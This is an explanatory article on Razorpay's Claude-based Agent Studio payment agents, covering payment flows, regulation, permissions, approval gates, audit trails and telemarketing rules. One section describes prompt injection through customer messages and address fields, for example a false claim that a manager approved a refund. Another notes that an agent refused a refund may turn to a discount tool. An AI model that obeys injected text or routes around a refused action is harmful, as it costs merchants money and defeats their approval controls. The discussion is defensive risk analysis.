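# Razorpay's Claude-based payment agents for merchants (March 2026)

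## What Razorpay announced, and the payment system behind it

Agent Studio is a marketplace and builder for AI agents that help merchants collect and track their money. Razorpay, a payments company in Bengaluru, announced it on 12 March 2026. The company built it with the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit from the American AI company Anthropic for making agents that run on its Claude models. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, messages and payment functions. For example, an agent could look up what a customer left in an abandoned purchase, decide which of the merchant's discounts to mention and send a payment link, whereas sending a reminder email one hour after every abandoned purchase doesn't require an agent.

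Razorpay sells to businesses, and most shoppers see it only as the payment form at the end of an online purchase. Its customers include the delivery service Blinkit and the bus-ticket seller redBus, according to a release on Amazon's press site. The agents work on what happens before and after a successful payment, and sometimes on what happens when a payment doesn't go through.

### From checkout to the merchant's account

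In Razorpay's *How Payment Gateway Works*, a payment begins when a customer picks goods and presses the pay button. The merchant's server asks Razorpay to create an order, and Razorpay returns an order number, which the merchant ties to its own record of the sale. The merchant uses that number to open the checkout, a payment form hosted by Razorpay, where the customer chooses a way to pay. Razorpay then sends an authentication request to the customer's bank. Once the bank confirms that the customer is really making this payment, Razorpay can take the money. The merchant must then "capture" the payment, which means accepting it as complete, either automatically or by hand.

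Many customers in India pay at this point by UPI (Unified Payments Interface), the country's instant bank-to-bank payment system, which is run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). The customer approves the payment with a PIN in a phone app, and the money leaves their bank account within seconds. The merchant receives it later, because it usually goes through a payment aggregator first.

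A payment aggregator collects payments for many merchants and passes the money on to them. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, supervises these companies. Its *Master Direction on Regulation of Payment Aggregator (PA)* (2025) requires an aggregator that is not a bank to get authorisation and to have a net worth of at least ₹15 crore (150 million rupees) when it applies. The aggregator must hold merchants' money in a separate escrow account at a commercial bank, and the balance at the end of each day must at least equal what it owes them. The Reserve Bank uses the term "payment gateway" only for a company that supplies the technology for routing payments and never handles the funds. Razorpay has a product named "Payment Gateway", which can confuse readers who know the term from the company's documentation.

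The last step is settlement, in which the aggregator transfers the collected money to the merchant's bank account. The Reserve Bank lets the two agree on the timing by contract, provided the contract is fair and states the timelines openly. Razorpay's *About Settlements* gives the standard settlement time for domestic payments as two working days after capture. A payment captured on a Monday therefore arrives on Wednesday, less Razorpay's fees, if no bank holiday falls in between. Merchants can ask for a faster service that settles within minutes.

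### Where the merchant loses money, or loses sight of it

Some customers open the checkout and never finish. They may dislike the delivery charge, their bank may decline the card, or a phone call may interrupt them. The merchant has an order number but no payment, and often doesn't know why.

Subscription payments fail differently because the customer is not there when they happen. Instead, the customer gives the merchant advance permission, called a mandate, to debit an account or card later. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a framework dated 21 April 2026, contains the current rules for electronic mandates. According to the summary in Taxmann's *RBI E-Mandate Framework 2026 for Recurring Payments*, the customer fully authenticates the first payment, and most later debits of up to ₹15,000 can go through without another check. The customer can withdraw the mandate at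 any time. If the account has too little money on the day of the debit, the renewal fails, and the merchant can lose a subscriber who did not intend to leave.

A chargeback reverses a completed payment. The customer's bank starts it after the customer disputes the payment, for instance because a parcel never arrived. Razorpay describes it in its glossary as a refund claim that sets off an official inquiry by the bank. The Reserve Bank requires aggregators to have a process for responding to chargebacks, but the merchant usually holds the evidence, which is scattered across a shop system, a courier's tracking page and old messages. Merchants without the time to gather it may lose disputes they could have won.

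The remaining problem is that a merchant with strong sales may still not know how much will be in the bank on Thursday, when salaries are due. Refunds are one reason. In an example from Razorpay's settlement documentation, a merchant captures payments of ₹500, ₹300 and ₹200 on the same day and refunds ₹100 to a customer. The balance no longer covers all three payments, so Razorpay settles the ₹500 and the ₹300 on schedule and holds the ₹200 until the next day. The merchant expected ₹1,000, or perhaps ₹900, and receives ₹800 before fees. A settlement can also fail altogether if the merchant's account is frozen, the account details are wrong or the bank rejects the transfer.

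It is hard to say how much all this costs Indian merchants. The nearest figures come from coverage of a rival, Cashfree Payments, which launched its own agent for merchants in August 2026. Business Standard's *Cashfree rolls out AI agents for merchants to automate payment operations* (2026) reports that the company was targeting ₹20,000 crore (200 billion rupees) in lost sales, and that a small or medium business could spend around 60 hours a week on payment operations. The first figure is a sales target, not a measured loss. The second equals one and a half full-time jobs, which is plausible for a busy online shop but less so for a small one, and the newspaper cites no survey to support it. Still, two competing companies built products around nearly the same list of chores, which suggests that the work is a real burden.

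### The announcement of 12 March 2026

Razorpay presented Agent Studio at the seventh edition of FTX, its event for customers and partners. In the press release, Razorpay (2026) described it as a team of AI specialists that a business could hire in one click, and named four agents that it called "production-ready". The agents deal with abandoned purchases, failed subscriptions, disputes and cash flow, which closely match the four troubles above.

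Razorpay named outside partners for two of the four agents. For abandoned purchases, it named Nugget, a customer-service AI from the food-delivery company Zomato, and SuperU, which makes voice agents. For failed subscriptions, it named ElevenLabs, which produces synthetic speech. The release lists no partners for the dispute and cash-flow agents.

Razorpay published a longer list, with eight entries, on its blog the same day. The agent for abandoned purchases appears twice, once for each partner, so the list covers seven distinct jobs. Three of those jobs are not in the press release.

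| Agent | Job, as Razorpay describes it | Named partner | In the press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned Cart Conversion | Contacts customers who left during checkout and tries to complete the sale | Nugget by Zomato; SuperU | Yes |
| Subscription Recovery | Analyses failed subscription payments, times new attempts and contacts the customer | ElevenLabs | Yes |
| Dispute Responder | Answers chargebacks with evidence | None | Yes |
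| Cashflow Forecaster | Predicts the cash position 3–7 days ahead and warns of shortfalls | None | Yes |
| RTO Shield | Flags risky cash-on-delivery orders before dispatch | None | No |
| RTO Insights | Looks for patterns in returned orders by postcode, product and customer | None | No |
| Settlement Insights | Sends a daily summary of settlements over WhatsApp | None | No |

RTO stands for "return to origin", the Indian courier trade's term for a parcel that goes back to the seller undelivered. Such returns are a particular problem with cash on delivery, where the customer pays at the door. A customer who has paid nothing may refuse the parcel or may have given an address the courier can't find, and the merchant then pays for shipping both ways. RTO Shield uses a language model to check whether an address makes sense, and it also uses a record of postcodes where deliveries often fail. These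 two agents work outside the payment flow described earlier. The Reserve Bank bars aggregators from running cash-on-delivery transactions through their escrow accounts, so the agents protect sales for which Razorpay does not collect the customer's money.

Razorpay (2026) published the blog post on 12 March and last changed it on 21 April, so it may not be exactly what merchants read on launch day. In a later explainer, the company calls the Dispute Responder the "Dispute Expert" and Abandoned Cart Conversion the "Cart Abandonment Recovery Agent", but the agents do the same jobs.

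Besides the ready-made agents, Razorpay announced a tool, "Build Your Agent", that merchants can use without writing code. A merchant describes a task in plain English, chooses which systems the agent may use and sets a few rules. The press release gives the example of an agent that reminds borrowers with a high risk of default to keep money ready in their accounts, which suggests that Razorpay had lenders in mind as well as shops.

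Harshil Mathur, Razorpay's co-founder and chief executive, said in the release that businesses "need intelligence that can act". In an interview with the news agency ANI, *Razorpay Launches AI Agent Studio to Automate Business Operations* (2026), he argued that large companies have teams for disputes and lost customers while small ones often do not, and that with agents "a single person can operate like a team of 100 agents". Irina Ghose, managing director of Anthropic India, said in the release that Razorpay's work showed agents addressing "real commerce challenges", and listed recovering revenue, resolving disputes and predicting cash flow. Neither gave a figure for money recovered or disputes won. Razorpay promises a "higher win-rate" in disputes in the release, but gives no win rate or baseline.

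Ghose's remark is about the tools for merchants. Razorpay had also worked with Anthropic on a February pilot that let customers pay from inside Claude, but the release mentions the pilot only as background.

### The Agentic Experience Platform

The same day, Razorpay launched a second product built with Claude, the Agentic Experience Platform, which replaces forms and menus with conversation when merchants deal with Razorpay itself. To open an account, a merchant supplies its PAN (the Indian tax number) and website address, and the system checks its identity against government records. Razorpay says this takes 5 minutes, down from 30 to 45. In the dashboard, a merchant can upload a bank statement and ask for it to be matched against its settlements. To connect a website or app to Razorpay, a developer gives a prompt to a coding tool such as Claude Code or Replit. This takes under ten minutes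 according to the release, and Mathur told ANI that his team had done it on stage in less than two. All of these timings come from the company. Razorpay also wrote in its blog post on the platform that a merchant could tell the dashboard to start a recovery attempt automatically after future failed payments, which is close to what Agent Studio's agents do. Like Agent Studio, the platform launched with an invitation to request early access.

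### A plan or a launch?

The platform was available to some merchants at launch and only planned for others. Abrar (2026), in *Razorpay unveils AI platform to automate payment operations for businesses*, reported a launch, and the trade publication The Paypers repeated the phrase "production-ready", which describes the state of the software rather than its availability to merchants. On the launch blog, the button under the list of agents read "Get Early Access" and led to an online form. The same post described much of the rest in the future tense. The no-code builder was in beta and "will enable" teams to make their own agents, and outside developers would be able to publish agents "over time". The press release, by contrast, described the builder in the present tense, as though merchants could already use it.

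Razorpay described the product's status more plainly in a follow-up explainer, written after questions from merchants, developers, journalists and regulators. Agent Studio was "currently available in early access", with a free 30-day trial for early partners, and the builder platform would launch on 9 May with a Build Day in Bangalore. Razorpay's product page gave the same date beside the words "build your own agent". Both documents describe the launch as upcoming, so they cannot show that the builder opened on time.

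The next firm date is 1 July 2026, when version 1.0 of the Agent Studio terms and conditions took effect. Merchants can accept the terms just by signing up on the product's web page (Razorpay, 2026), so Agent Studio looks more like an ordinary product than a trial for chosen partners. The terms also cover a wider range of work than the March announcement did, including an "agentic workflow builder" and a product called Slash, whose agents read and change a merchant's source code and submit the changes for human review.

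The terms list subscription recovery, dispute responses and cash-flow forecasting among the services, but not abandoned purchases. The list is open-ended, so the omission does not prove that Razorpay withdrew the cart agent. The reason may be that partners Nugget and SuperU power the agent's two versions, while the terms define an agent as one that Razorpay's software company deploys. Asianet Newsable's launch report is consistent with that reading, since it called those two the "first external agents" on the platform.

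Standard terms do not establish general availability, because a company can write a contract for anyone who signs up and still decide whom to let in or which agents to switch on. Razorpay's terms allow for this with a clause on features offered as "beta", "preview" or "early access", which come as they are and with no promised level of service. The terms do not specify which of the March agents are finished and which are early access, nor do they state that Agent Studio is open to every merchant. It is fair to say that Razorpay had working agents in limited use from March and a standard contract for them from July. It remains unconfirmed whether any merchant who wanted the four original agents could have them after that date.

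## How an agent runs, from trigger to logged action

Agent Studio's agents do different jobs but run in much the same way. A trigger starts the agent, the agent collects data, the model chooses a step, Razorpay's software checks that step, the merchant may have to approve it, and the platform carries it out and logs it. Razorpay has described this process twice, in its follow-up explainer and in the July terms, and the two accounts differ on how quickly a merchant can stop an agent and which actions need the merchant's approval.

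### What starts a run, and what the agent can see

Under Razorpay's terms, a run can start with a merchant's request, a schedule or a named event. A schedule would suit a forecast of the week's cash. For a dispute, the natural trigger is an event, such as a bank starting a chargeback after a customer reports that her ₹2,400 kettle never arrived.

To answer it, the agent needs the order, the courier's record and perhaps the messages between the shop and the customer. It gets them through connectors, which are authorised links to other systems. In its explainer, Razorpay lists several that need no setup, including those for its own payment data, WhatsApp, SMS, email and the shipping service Shiprocket. The connectors for the shop software Shopify and the accounting program Tally need a one-time login. The merchant signs in to the outside service and grants access there through a standard method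 called OAuth, so Razorpay doesn't need the password. Merchants can request a connector that doesn't exist yet, and Razorpay estimates that building and releasing one takes about a week. Large customers can have connectors that only their own agents may use.

A single login opens the connector to all of the merchant's agents, which makes the permissions for each agent important. Before switching on an agent, the merchant approves which data it may read, which actions it may take and when it must ask first.

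The agent has less to guess because it reads prices and stock levels directly from the records the merchant's own shop uses. The records it reads can still be wrong. For example, a courier's system may show "delivered" for a parcel left at the wrong door, and the agent could repeat that in its reply to the bank.

### The loop that Anthropic supplies

The Claude Agent SDK handles the steps between the data and the action. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes it as a library that developers run in their own process, with the same tools and control loop as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. This fits Razorpay's statement that the agents run on its own infrastructure, although the model the loop calls may run elsewhere. Anthropic sells a separate product, Managed Agents, for developers who want it to host the whole agent.

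Anthropic's documentation of the loop divides a run into turns. Claude receives the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. It replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The SDK runs any requested tool and passes the result back to Claude, which replies again. The loop ends when Claude replies without requesting a tool.

In Anthropic's programming example, Claude runs some tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they pass, all in four turns. Claude could handle the kettle dispute in a similar way. It might look up the order, request the courier's record, find that a neighbour signed for the parcel, fetch the customer's messages and draft a reply. Nobody has to write that sequence in advance. If the courier's record showed that the parcel was lost, Claude might recommend accepting the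 chargeback instead.

The developer can cap the number of turns or the amount a run spends. Without a cap, the loop continues until Claude finishes. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in live use. The SDK checks spending against the limit only after each response arrives, so a run can exceed its budget by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

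Claude can request a tool, but the SDK controls whether it runs. Anthropic's permissions documentation lists the checks in order. The developer's checking code, called a hook, runs first and can refuse the request. The SDK then checks the rules that forbid the tool, the rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, and the rules that allow the tool outright. If none of these settles the request, the SDK calls a function that the developer can use, for example, to ask a person for approval.

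If a developer puts a refund tool on the allowed list and writes a ₹5,000 limit into that last function, the limit has no effect, because the SDK approves each refund before the request reaches the function. Anthropic warns about this and recommends using a hook for such checks, since hooks also run on requests that an allow rule would approve.

A refused tool call doesn't necessarily end the run. Claude receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. A payment agent that is refused a refund might therefore try another tool that can give money away, such as one that issues discount codes, so a limit on refunds needs matching limits on all such tools.

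The SDK also manages the context window, which holds all the information available to the model during a session, including instructions, tool descriptions and tool results. As the window fills, the SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. A single dispute would hardly fill the window, but an agent working through a month of failed payments in one run might, and it could lose a rule the merchant gave only at the start, such as a limit on how often to contact each customer. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the SDK resends with every request.

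A developer can also resume a saved session with its earlier context restored. This would suit an agent that drafts a reply in the evening and waits until morning for the merchant's consent.

### What Razorpay has disclosed about its own version

All of this describes what a developer can do with the SDK, and Razorpay has disclosed much less about how it used it. Its press release, launch post and product page mention the SDK but don't name a Claude model. The SDK lets developers choose the model, so Razorpay's use of it doesn't reveal which one the company chose.

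The July terms mention both AI models that Razorpay operates and models from outside providers, who are named in a separate register. Razorpay may change the models, prompts and guardrails after a merchant signs up, but it undertakes to notify merchants when a change is likely to alter an agent's behaviour in a way that matters to their business. The audit trail must record the models used in each run, so a merchant should be able to check there which model handled the kettle dispute.

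Razorpay hasn't explained where its own checks run either. They could be hooks inside the SDK, or separate software that examines an action after the SDK has allowed it. Separate software would offer more protection against a mistake in the SDK's settings.

### Read, communications and transactional actions

Razorpay's terms sort the agents' actions into classes, and merchants can set approval rules by class. Three of the classes concern payments.

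| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Queries, retrieval and analysis that send no data to a third party and start no communication | Looking up an order |
| Communications | Email, SMS, WhatsApp, voice and other messages to customers | Calling a subscriber whose payment failed |
| Transactional | Actions with a financial, contractual or regulatory consequence, including changes to records in a connected system | Answering a chargeback, starting a refund or retrying a subscription payment |

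The terms contain two further classes, for writing and running code, which mainly concern the software-engineering product Slash.

Some of the agents' ordinary work doesn't fit neatly into one of the payment classes. The Settlement Insights agent's daily WhatsApp summary isn't a read action, because it starts a communication, but it isn't a communications action under the terms either, because the recipient isn't a customer. This gap can do little harm. The cart agent's offers are harder to classify, because a message with a discount and a payment link is a communication, but the discount also has a financial consequence. Razorpay doesn't state in the terms which class takes priority, so a merchant who requires approval only for transactional actions might find that discounts go out without it.

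### Razorpay's checks before an action

Razorpay says in its explainer that every action must pass a set of checks before it takes effect. These checks test whether the action is within regulatory and policy limits, compare amounts and discounts with the merchant's settings, and cover the handling of personal data. The platform also blocks actions outside the permissions the merchant approved and watches for behaviour that doesn't match the agent's purpose.

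The software can check amounts by comparing two numbers. If the merchant allows at most 10% off an abandoned purchase and the model proposes 15%, the software can refuse. Permissions are similarly simple, because an agent is either allowed to start refunds or not. Deciding whether behaviour fits an agent's purpose takes more judgement, and Razorpay doesn't explain how the platform does it.

These checks can't catch every error. In the kettle dispute, the agent might attach the delivery record for a different order from the same customer. The evidence would be wrong even though the agent has permission to answer disputes, the amount is right and the personal data belongs to the right person. Razorpay says it also catches errors after execution, and that repeated mistakes lead to review and correction. This should improve later runs, but it doesn't withdraw a reply the bank has already received.

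### Approval gates and the default

An approval gate makes an agent wait for the merchant's consent. The terms require Razorpay to provide dashboard controls that let the merchant require manual approval for a whole class of actions, or for any action above a threshold, such as a sum of money or a number of recipients. A shop might let an agent refund up to ₹1,000 or message 20 customers on its own, but require approval for larger refunds or mass messages.

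A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. With a threshold of ₹1,000, an agent that wrongly made 50 refunds of ₹900 would give away ₹45,000 without triggering the gate. The wording of the terms allows for a cumulative limit, but Razorpay doesn't promise one.

Razorpay offers a review-first mode for merchants who want more control. The agent gathers the evidence and drafts the reply, then holds it for the merchant. Razorpay recommends that teams that don't yet trust full automation start with this mode. This seems sensible, since the merchant can compare a few weeks of drafts with what its own staff would have sent. In other cases, the agent passes sensitive decisions to the merchant, typically over WhatsApp.

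Many small merchants will never change these settings, so the default matters. If a merchant sets no gates, a default classification applies, and the terms refer to the Agent Studio documentation for its contents. Razorpay's *Privacy Policy* (2026) refers to the same documentation. Neither the terms nor the policy states the default, so a merchant can't learn from them whether an agent would start a refund on the first day without being asked.

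Stripe, an American payments company, lists default approval rules in *Set up two-party approvals* for agents that act on a merchant's account with their own access keys. The rules cover sensitive actions such as creating a refund, cancelling a subscription and starting an outbound payment. Requests expire after 14 days without approval. Razorpay gives no expiry period in its terms or explainer. A merchant facing a bank's deadline in a dispute would want to know what happens to a draft that nobody answers.

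Razorpay's explainer makes the broader promise that no agent takes an irreversible action "without explicit merchant approval". It also says that large transfers and deletions need double confirmation and can never be approved automatically. The terms contain no such rule. Under them, the merchant sets the approval gates or keeps the defaults, and is responsible for choosing settings that suit its business.

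Both statements could be true if the default holds every irreversible action and the merchant can't remove that gate. But the explainer's promise is hard to take literally. Nobody can undo a phone call or a WhatsApp message, and the same explainer describes agents that call customers and a dispute agent that may submit a response itself. Razorpay must mean something narrower, probably close to its two examples of large transfers and deletions, and it doesn't define "large". Under the terms, the entire agreement also consists only of the terms themselves, the privacy policy and any order forms or price schedules, so a merchant would probably struggle to enforce the explainer's promise as part of the contract.

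### Stopping an agent

Razorpay's explainer describes switching an agent off as "One tap. Immediate." Under the terms, a merchant can pause any or all agents at any time. The pause prevents new runs, but an agent that has already started will finish its current run, including any actions and data processing.

This matters more in longer runs. A run that handles one dispute risks one unwanted reply, but if a run messages 500 customers about failed payments, a merchant who notices a mistake in the first message may be unable to stop the other 499. Razorpay doesn't disclose how it divides such work into runs. A merchant can ask before using an agent for bulk messages, and a gate on the number of recipients would reduce the risk.

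The privacy policy is slightly less restrictive than the terms. Its general section says a run in progress may finish, or the merchant may cancel it "using the controls the Product provides". The section on Slash says any run can be cancelled midway, but the section on Agent Studio offers no such control. Razorpay calls the restriction a technical limitation, but it doesn't appear to come from the Claude Agent SDK. A hook can refuse each tool request before the tool runs, so a developer could write one that checks whether the merchant has pressed pause. Razorpay may have good reasons not to do this, since stopping an agent between two related actions can leave records that don't match.

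Razorpay can also pause an agent on its own initiative if it reasonably believes the agent is malfunctioning, breaking the law or likely to cause harm. It must then notify the merchant without undue delay.

### What the audit trail records

After the action comes the record. For every run, the terms require Razorpay to log:

- an identifier for the run, its date and time, and what triggered it, including the name of any user who started it by hand;
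- the agent and its version, the connectors and data sources it used, and the AI models with their providers;
- the inputs, the output, the actions taken and the outcome, including failures and retries.

Razorpay must keep these entries for at least 12 months, or at least ten years for actions on financial data, such as settlements, refunds, disputes and chargebacks, to match the rules on account books and tax records. After two years, the entry for an abandoned-purchase call may therefore be gone, while the one for the kettle dispute should still be there. Razorpay can add entries but not alter old ones, and it applies cryptographic timestamps. Only a named group of its staff may see the trail, and the system logs their access. Merchants can search their own trail and export it in a machine-readable form, though Razorpay may charge for large or frequent exports.

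The terms require a fairly thorough record of inputs, outputs and actions, but not of reasons. Razorpay promises in the explainer that merchants can see what an agent did, when "and why". A merchant can often infer the reason from the inputs, for example if the agent contested a chargeback after seeing a courier's note that a neighbour had signed for the parcel. In less obvious cases, the record may not show why the model chose one step over another. The terms also don't require the name of whoever approved an action at a gate. Razorpay may record it anyway, but a business with several staff would want that in writing.

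The terms also largely exclude features in beta, preview or early access from the audit and security provisions, so merchants can't count on the contractual audit trail for any agent still in early access. The exclusion stops applying only under narrow conditions, including gross negligence or wilful misconduct by Razorpay.

### Certifying agents for the marketplace

Besides the checks that apply while an agent runs, Razorpay reviews each agent before merchants can install it from the marketplace. According to the explainer, the review covers how the agent makes decisions, which data it can see, what it can do and whether it complies with data-protection rules. Automated screening looks for manipulative sales language, such as invented deadlines. After approval, Razorpay monitors agents, tracks their error patterns and can remove those that develop problems.

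The review should reduce the risk that careless outside developers pose to merchants. It's hard to tell how strict the review is, because the explainer doesn't include a pass mark, a description of the test cases or the number of agents rejected. Razorpay also certifies its own agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Razorpay holds each agent's provider responsible for the agent's logic and outcomes, and takes responsibility itself for the platform's limits on amounts and actions.

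Certification applies to agents published to the marketplace. Razorpay doesn't say in the explainer that it reviews agents merchants build only for their own use.

### Building an agent in plain English

The no-code builder is meant for creating private agents like these. Razorpay wrote in its launch post that finance and operations teams would be able to define an agent's workflows, guardrails and triggers themselves.

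In Razorpay's example of an agent for lenders, the merchant asks it to "Proactively follow up with my high-risk loan defaulters" and remind them to keep the money ready. The builder creates the agent "instantly", though the short request leaves much open. It doesn't specify a trigger, so the agent might write three days before an instalment is due or every morning. It also doesn't limit the number of reminders or make clear who should receive them, since a "defaulter" has already missed a payment but a "high-risk" borrower may only be likely to miss one.

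How the terms apply depends on who chooses the recipients. If the lender supplies a list of borrowers and the agent only reminds them, it is subject to the usual rules on consent to calls and messages. A reminder to keep ₹8,000 in an account isn't a credit decision in any ordinary sense. If the agent itself works out which borrowers are high-risk, the lender has a language model's risk judgement and may be tempted to reuse it when a borrower asks for a second loan.

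The terms restrict that second use. A merchant may not base a credit decision on an agent's output unless it has independently verified the output, is authorised to make such decisions and has told the affected person that AI was involved. The terms also prohibit any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person without meaningful human review. So a lender could use the agent to remind a borrower, but before refusing the next loan because of the agent's label, it would have to verify the label, have a person review the decision and tell the borrower that AI was involved. The privacy policy is less strict on credit decisions. It bars agent outputs only as the "sole basis" for them and omits the disclosure requirement.

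Lenders can still use the platform. The privacy policy lists loan identifiers, instalments, collections data and identity-check documents among the information that Agent Studio may process. Razorpay makes the lender responsible for keeping the agents within the credit rules. The builder would be safer if it prompted users to specify recipients, timing and frequency before creating an agent like the one in the press release. Razorpay promises that merchants will review an agent's data and actions before activation. That would cover part of this, but approving access to loan records doesn't determine how often the agent may call.

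### When a customer's text contains instructions

When an agent reads a customer's words, its language model receives them as text in the same context window as the merchant's rules. The model has to infer which words are instructions and which are only material to work on, and it sometimes gets this wrong. An ordinary order form doesn't have this weakness because it only stores what the customer types.

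Suppose the kettle's buyer writes to the shop that the manager has already approved a full refund and that the assistant should process it now. A person would check with the manager. A model might do the same, or it might treat the message as fact, or even as an order. Security researchers call the deliberate use of such text "prompt injection". The text can also arrive in the delivery addresses, dispute correspondence and phone call transcripts that Agent Studio processes, since customers at least partly supply the words in each.

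The general part of Razorpay's July 2026 privacy policy offers defences, "where applicable", against malicious instructions hidden in content. For Slash, the policy also describes isolated working environments, lists of permitted tools and several layers of defence against prompt injection. The part on Agent Studio has no matching passage. That doesn't prove that the payment agents lack such defences, since Razorpay may have written more about Slash because it handles source code. But a customer who wants a refund has an obvious motive to try prompt injection, so merchants have reason to ask what protects these agents.

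The damage that false text can do depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads data can produce a misleading report, while one that can start refunds can lose money. The checks on amounts and permissions should stop a refund larger than the payment or an action the merchant never allowed, but they help less when the false text leads to a permitted action. In RTO Shield's address check, for example, a buyer could add a line to the address field claiming that the courier had verified the address. If the model treated the claim as true, a doubtful cash-on-delivery parcel would go out, with no suspicious amount for the platform to catch.

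Requiring the merchant's approval helps only if the merchant sees enough information to judge the request. If a customer falsely claims that the manager agreed to a refund, and the agent repeats this as fact in its WhatsApp message, a busy shop owner may approve it. The owner is more likely to notice the false claim if the request shows the customer's own words beside the payment record.

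## Recovering abandoned purchases

The abandoned-cart agent contacts customers who reached a merchant's checkout and left without paying. It tries to find out why they left, may offer a discount, and sends a link to complete the purchase. Because the agent is trying to sell to people who didn't ask for a call, India's rules on commercial calls and sales tactics matter more for it than for an agent that answers chargebacks.

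### From an unpaid order to a payment link

The software has to infer that a customer has left from an order that stays unpaid. Razorpay's own record begins only when the customer presses the pay button. If someone puts headphones in a cart and closes the page before that, the agent can detect this only through the shop's system, for instance through the Shopify connector. Razorpay doesn't state how long the agent waits before it treats an order as abandoned. If it waits only five minutes, it may count customers who are still trying to pay.

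The agent then reads the cart and the point where the customer stopped. If a card was declined, the agent can sensibly suggest another way to pay. It is harder to tell why a customer left just after the delivery charge appeared. Razorpay's press release describes an agent that starts a conversation to learn why the customer left, while its explainer describes a call already "matched to why they left". These descriptions can both be right if the agent opens with a guess from the checkout record and lets the customer correct it.

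Before making contact, the agent needs a phone number or email address, valid consent and a channel. Razorpay calls the agent "voice-led" in its press release but also mentions conversations by message. In the launch post of the same day and on the product page, it describes contact by WhatsApp or email and doesn't mention calls. The agent probably supports all these channels, but a merchant should check which ones its version offers. Calls interrupt people more than messages do, and Razorpay charges for voice minutes and message delivery on top of the agent's fee.

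If the customer agrees to buy, the agent sends a payment link for the final price, and the customer pays through it in the usual way.

### How an automated voice call works

The agent has two versions, one powered by SuperU and the other by Nugget, and Razorpay's launch post describes both in identical words. According to The Paypers, SuperU and Razorpay demonstrated a voice agent that recognises when a caller is ready to buy, generates a Razorpay payment link and completes the transaction during the call. The Paypers also says the customer does not need to take any direct action at the point of payment. That is hard to reconcile with the use of a payment link, because a customer normally has to open the link and approve the payment.

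Nugget began as Zomato's internal customer-support tool. Entrepreneur reports that it was handling over 15 million support interactions a month for Zomato, Blinkit and the supplier Hyperpure when Zomato opened it to other businesses. Zomato also said that Nugget's chat and voice agents could resolve up to 80% of customer queries. Those customers had contacted support with a problem, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people will buy headphones after an unexpected call. Zomato declined to elaborate on how Nugget works, according to Inc42's *Zomato's GenAI Bet*.

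Voice agents commonly combine speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. When a customer says the delivery charge was too high, speech recognition turns the sound into text. The language model reads that text together with the cart, the merchant's rules and the conversation so far, then writes a reply or requests a tool, such as one that looks up coupons. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. The system also has to judge whether a pause means the customer has finished, and stop talking when the customer interrupts. The customer hears the combined delay from these steps as silence. Some newer systems avoid part of this delay by using a single model that takes in and produces sound directly.

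In the three-part design, a transcription error in the first step affects the later ones. Traffic noise may cause "I don't want it" to be transcribed as "I want it". The language model receives only the text, so it sends a payment link to someone who has just refused, and the refusal is not recorded on the opt-out list. The agent can reduce this risk by repeating what it understood before it acts.

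Speech recognition is harder when people mix languages, as many Indians do with Hindi and English. Razorpay has announced that it will add technology from Sarvam, an Indian AI company, to Agent Studio so that businesses can build agents that speak Hindi, Hinglish and other Indian languages.

### What the agent may offer

According to Razorpay, the agent can only offer coupons that the merchant has already set up in Razorpay, and the discount can't exceed the merchant's maximum. If a pair of headphones costs ₹1,500 and the maximum is 10%, the lowest price the agent may offer is ₹1,350.

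Within that ceiling, the agent decides which coupons to offer which customers. It could offer 10% to everyone, including a customer whose card failed and who would have paid the full price with another card. Each such discount costs the merchant ₹150. Regular customers may also learn that leaving the checkout earns them a discount. The merchant would spend less if the agent first asked why the customer left and offered a discount only if the price was the problem. In the sample greeting in Razorpay's press release, however, the agent mentions the abandoned headphones and offers a "loyalty discount" before the customer has said anything.

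The ceiling is also easier to enforce on a payment link than in speech. Software can check the amount on a link before sending it. During a call, the model generates its sentences as it speaks, and it might offer 15% off when the link will show 10%. Razorpay says it validates every action before execution, but it doesn't explain whether a spoken sentence counts as an action. A customer who hears one price and sees a higher one has a fair complaint, even if the merchant set up its coupons correctly.

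### Rules on calls and messages

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) regulates commercial calls and texts. In a press release on its February 2025 amendments, TRAI (2025) separates promotional communications from service and transactional ones. Promotional calls must come from numbers in the 140 series, and promotional texts must carry a label in the sender's name and offer a way to opt out. Businesses may not use ordinary ten-digit numbers for telemarketing.

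A message about an abandoned cart could count as either service or promotional. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, service communications include those that help someone complete an ongoing purchase, but TRAI narrowed the category because businesses were using it to send promotions. "Your card payment failed, here is a link to try again" sounds like a service message, but adding 10% off makes it sound like a promotion. If the agent offers a coupon, it may therefore need to use a different number and a different approved text. The cautious choice is to treat every contact that mentions a discount as promotional.

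Banks, insurers and government bodies make service calls from the 1600 number series, and TRAI has created a 1601 series for other sectors. Prokerala's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026) reports that the first phase covers utilities such as electricity and gas companies. An online headphone shop isn't in that group, so even for a pure service call it would have to ask its telecom operator which number to use.

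Under the 2025 amendments, a customer's consent to contact about an ongoing transaction lasts seven days. TRAI amended the regulations again on 18 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *Trai tightens spam curbs, brings A2P calls under regulatory framework* (2026), a business may now contact a customer for seven days after an inquiry if the customer made it in writing or digitally and the business keeps verifiable proof. It isn't clear whether a half-completed checkout counts as an inquiry. Either way, a merchant without broader consent would be wise to stop after a week.

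The September amendment also covers calls that software starts without a person dialling, including calls with an artificial voice, so it applies to the cart agent's calls. The merchant must tell its telecom operator in advance that it uses such calls and which numbers they come from. Any call outside that declaration counts as spam. Operators may charge up to 5 paise (₹0.05) a minute for automated calls, with exemptions for the designated number series, according to Business Standard's *Trai tightens anti-spam rules, brings AI-based detection under framework* (2026). Being treated as a spammer is a much bigger risk for most merchants than this charge.

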